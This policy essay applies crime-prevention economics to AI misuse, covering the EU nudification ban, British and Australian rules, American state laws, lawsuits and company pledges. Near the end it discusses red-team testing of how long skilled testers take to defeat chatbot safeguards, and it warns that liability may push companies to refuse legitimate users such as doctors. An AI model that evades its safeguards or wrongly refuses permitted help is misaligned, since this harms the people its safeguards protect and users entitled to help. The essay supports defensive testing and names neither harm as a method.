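A company may not build a safeguard even if it passes a proportionality test, because the company would pay for it while other people got most of the benefit. Criminologists noticed this problem with ordinary goods long before chatbots. Brown (2013), in *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, repeats a comparison between crime and pollution as costs that businesses create and the public bears. He cites a British estimate for 2003–04 that the average burglary involved £846 in stolen property and cost the criminal justice system £1,137. The manufacturers of the stolen televisions and laptops paid none of these costs and probably sold some of the replacements.

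Manufacturers are especially reluctant to add safeguards when the change is expensive or unproven, when the public thinks the crime is trivial, or when a product is too new for anyone to know its weaknesses. American carmakers of the 1960s and 1970s preferred to blame careless owners for thefts. Asking owners to take more care achieved little. Researchers in Plymouth tested the doors and windows of 1,000 cars before a publicity campaign and 1,000 after, and found about 19 per cent insecure both times.

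The immobiliser shows how large the gap between private and public benefit can be. Brown cites Dutch estimates that the device cost about €1,500 for every theft it prevented, while each theft cost society between €5,000 and €12,000. Its benefit to society was therefore at least three times its cost. But a carmaker deciding alone would have counted only the cost of the device and how much more buyers would pay for a safer car.

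### Cars, cloned calls and stolen phones

The Home Office at first assumed that carmakers would improve security once shown how, but they mostly did not. In 1992, with vehicle crime at a record level, the Home Secretary called them to a meeting and threatened to name the models stolen most often. The first ranking, Houghton's *Car Theft in England and Wales* (1992), came out that year. In *U.K. Car Theft Index*, Laycock (2004) describes the ranking as a way to pressure manufacturers. She edited the series in which Houghton's report appeared, so her account is well informed but not neutral.

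The ranking gave buyers a reason to avoid badly secured cars. Its effect is hard to judge because the European Union adopted a requirement for immobilisers in 1995, and carmakers then had to fit them whatever buyers thought. Brown concludes that persuasion and public shaming were not enough without a law.

Phone companies fought cloning without a law like that because the losses fell on them. When a customer's bill included calls made on a cloned phone, the company usually cancelled the charges, and it might still owe another network for carrying the calls. By preventing cloning, PINs and fraud-detection software could pay for themselves.

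The industry had much weaker reasons to act on smartphone theft, because the owner bore the loss and the maker and network often gained a sale. In 2013, prosecutors in New York and San Francisco began pressing publicly for a remote lock that would make a stolen phone useless. Apple introduced one that year, but the American networks resisted a general requirement, arguing that hackers could abuse the lock. Minnesota and California then passed laws requiring such a lock on new phones from July 2015. California's law also required phones to prompt owners to turn the lock on during set-up, so owners did not have to find the setting themselves. Makers were unlikely to design separate phones for two states, so the laws had an effect well beyond those states.

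### Who bears the loss when someone misuses a chatbot

A girl shown in a fake nude picture may never have used the product that made it. Her school and the police have to deal with some of the consequences, but the AI company doesn't have to unless someone takes action against it. A romance scam victim loses her savings. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many victims of scams that trick people into making bank transfers, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives banks a strong reason to look for scams, but a company whose chatbot wrote the affectionate messages doesn't have to contribute to the refund.

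A published ranking of chatbots would also have less influence on consumers than the car index, because choosing a chatbot that refuses to nudify people doesn't protect the user the way choosing a secure car protects the buyer's own car. Rankings such as FAR.AI's security leaderboard may still influence businesses, which don't want their brands associated with a scandal.

Misuse does some harm to AI companies through bad publicity, investigations and the loss of cautious business customers. But human reviewers are expensive, and users annoyed by refusals can move to a more permissive competitor. X's first restriction on Grok's image editing gave people a reason to subscribe. A company that would like to do more may therefore welcome a law that also applies to its competitors. Brown gives this as one argument for regulating manufacturers.

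### The European ban on nudification systems

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that European law used to deal mainly with how sexual deepfakes spread on platforms. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to the tools themselves, adding two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act. One covers systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both took effect on 2 December 2026.

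A provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. For a general product, such as a chatbot with a photo editor, the ban applies only if the abusive output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Providers must plan for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass safeguards, and correct misuse that they observe or others report. A company that has written a crime script for nudification has already done much of the analysis this requires.

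The regulation lists possible safeguards, such as data cleaning, refusal training, classifiers and usage restrictions, but does not require any of them. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

The ban does not cover fraud, or realistic pictures in which the person is partly undressed but no intimate parts show. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made of real women would therefore fall outside it, although Belgium's digital policy minister backed it as the "Grok amendment". The prohibition on *use* applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a pupil who nudifies a classmate is a matter for criminal law. That division seems sensible, since situational prevention focuses mainly on whoever controls the setting.

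The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. It covers open-source releases, but developers only have to make corrections that are reasonable given how they distributed the system, which limits what the ban can require for copies people already have. It is also unclear whether adding a small file trained on one woman's photographs counts as "significant technical modification". If it does, much of the nudification people do on their own computers falls outside the developer's duty.

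The new AI Act ban carries heavy penalties, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Guidance is also limited, since Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new prohibitions.

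The ban will probably change the behaviour of large companies with European customers and revenue to lose, but it is less likely to deter an anonymous operator who already takes payment through Telegram.

### Britain and Australia

Ofcom's code for search engines, issued under Britain's Online Safety Act, is the clearest case of a regulator adopting the research on warnings. It recommends that large general search services respond to searches whose wording clearly suggests that someone is looking for CSAM with a warning that the material is illegal and a link to help. This applies only to search engines, so it does not cover a chatbot that answers the same request from its training.

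The Act was designed for two kinds of service. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* describes them as services where users may encounter what other users post or generate, and services that include a search engine. A chatbot that searches the web or lets people share its output can fall under the Act, but a standalone chatbot that does neither is outside it. When Ofcom investigated X over Grok's sexualised images, it could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way.

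The government began consulting on this gap on 8 December 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the proposals cover chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that risk. Fines could reach £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and regulations are due later that year, so the duties do not yet extend to any more providers. Because they concern illegal content, they may not cover an affectionate message that a chatbot writes for a scammer, which may be legal when it is written.

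Ofcom is meanwhile strengthening its codes for other services. The department's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains drafts that Ofcom submitted on 16 November, including a new code on technology for detecting abuse material not yet in any database. The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the changes extend image matching to more sites, including pornography services. The new code applies to services where users can encounter each other's content, so it does not cover standalone chatbots either.

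In Australia, an industry standard in force since December 2024 requires high-risk image generators, and sites that distribute AI models, to act against the use of these tools to make child sexual abuse material and other seriously illegal material. Industry codes that took full effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots capable of sexual or self-harm content to keep children from accessing that content, with age checks where the risk is high. Companies that breach the rules face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes on children's access do little to stop an adult who wants to deceive or humiliate another adult.

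*Designing for Safety*, a toolkit eSafety published in March 2026, gives much broader advice on designing against abuse, but companies can ignore it. The Australian government's planned digital duty of care, announced in November 2024, would give the same idea some legal force. It would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm instead of waiting for complaints about particular posts.

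### American states and the courts

American states have regulated chatbots mostly to protect the people who use them.

| Law | What it requires | Whom it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, companion chatbots (January 2026) | A protocol for users who mention suicide; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit images | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs | Most harm that users do to others |
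| New York, AI companions (November 2025) | Detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help; regular reminders that the companion is not human | Operators of AI companions | Harm to other people |
| California, deepfake pornography (January 2026) | Ending services to a deepfake pornography site within 30 days of receiving evidence about it, or facing a presumption of liability | Such sites and the companies that keep them running | Fraud |

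The deepfake law fits the crime script best, because it puts pressure on the hosting and payment companies that a nudification site needs. The federal Take It Down Act applies at the end of the script, once someone has shared the picture.

Lawsuits could shift more of the loss onto AI companies. Section 230, a federal law, has long protected websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have not settled whether it also protects AI companies from liability for what their models write. The argument that it does not is fairly strong, since the user supplied only the request.

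One case suggests that a lawsuit can lead a company to change its product. In 2024 the mother of a Florida boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, arguing that its chatbot was a defective product. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. The company later stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Regulators and other families were also pressing the company by the time it made the change, so the first lawsuit may not have been the only cause.

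Lawsuits over misuse are harder for plaintiffs to win because another person chose to commit the offence. OpenAI faces claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting partly because its staff had reviewed the killer's account, and a company that never looked at its users' conversations might have been harder to blame. If courts hold companies liable only for abuse they knew about, some will prefer not to look for it. A legal duty to look for serious abuse would remove that incentive.

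### What the companies promised

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another American nonprofit, announced a set of child-safety principles for generative AI. Thorn (2025) lists 11 companies that pledged to follow them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, is not on the list. The principles concern AI-generated CSAM and other sexual harms to children, so they do not cover adults who are nudified or defrauded.

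Meta (2024) committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate", wording that left room for judgement. Thorn announced that every participant would release progress updates, and Stability AI said these would be annual, starting in 2025.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the first annual update, highlights "real wins". But Thorn organised the scheme and sells detection software to technology companies, so it is poorly placed to audit it. There seems to be no independent audit of whether the signatories kept their promises. Outsiders could do one much as researchers tested Instagram's safety features, although testing for CSAM itself would need legal authority.

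Civitai, a site where people share image models, was among the original signatories of the principles on children. It still hosted models that reproduced real people's likenesses until May 2025, when it banned them under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Hosting models of adults did not necessarily breach those principles, but the threat to Civitai's payments led to a change that a year of membership had not.

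Companies' promises may matter more now that there are also laws. A regulator deciding what counts as the "state of the art" could reasonably start with a safeguard that 11 companies have publicly endorsed.

### Requiring a result or a named measure

Lawmakers can require a result, such as a product that reliably doesn't nudify people, or a specific measure, such as a warning or an age check. A specific measure is much easier to verify, because an inspector can type in a search and see whether the warning appears. A small company also knows exactly what to build.

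Offenders also know what a security standard requires if it prescribes a fixed construction. Brown cites Ekblom's argument that standards should instead specify performance, such as how long a product withstands an attack. If every car has the same lock, thieves who learn to defeat one can defeat them all. A law that prescribed a particular filter for chatbots would be even more vulnerable, because a trick for getting past it can spread online within hours.

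A fixed list of measures can also become the most that companies do. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services* explains that a provider which adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the related duties. This gives companies certainty but little legal reason to go further if the measures prove weak. At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's hearing *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the child-safety duties began. Companies may have applied the measures badly or late, so the finding does not prove that Ofcom chose the wrong ones, but it does show why a regulator should track harm to children as well as the number of measures adopted.

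A duty to reach a result lets companies change their designs, but someone has to decide what counts as success. The EU's "reasonable and adequate" standard sets no numerical threshold. It also relies on the state of the art, which is a little circular, since the standard will be low if no company has tested its safeguards properly. Companies will also prefer to be judged by refusal rates on their own test prompts, which do not show what a persistent user can get from the product.

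A better test would resemble the attack times Ekblom had in mind. The AI Security Institute already measures how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. A regulator could require a product to withstand a set number of hours of attempts by a skilled tester, using an ordinary account, to obtain a sexual image of a consenting volunteer. The testers should change their methods every year and keep them secret beforehand. European companies can legally do some testing of this kind even for CSAM, because the new ban exempts red-teaming where national law provides a defence.

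Duties to reach a result also risk making companies block too much. A company that can be fined 7 per cent of turnover for missing abuse, but faces no penalty for turning away a doctor or a survivor, has a financial reason to refuse too often. The same testers should therefore also check for wrongful refusals.

The California phone law is a reasonable model for combining required results with required measures. It required that stolen phones be unusable and let makers choose the technology, but it also required a prompt to turn the lock on. For AI products, matching uploads against known abuse images is understood well enough for regulators to require it specifically, but protection against nudification and fraud is changing too quickly for that. Small companies that can't afford expert testers could instead follow a list of approved measures, provided the regulator replaces measures that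 people have learned to get past.
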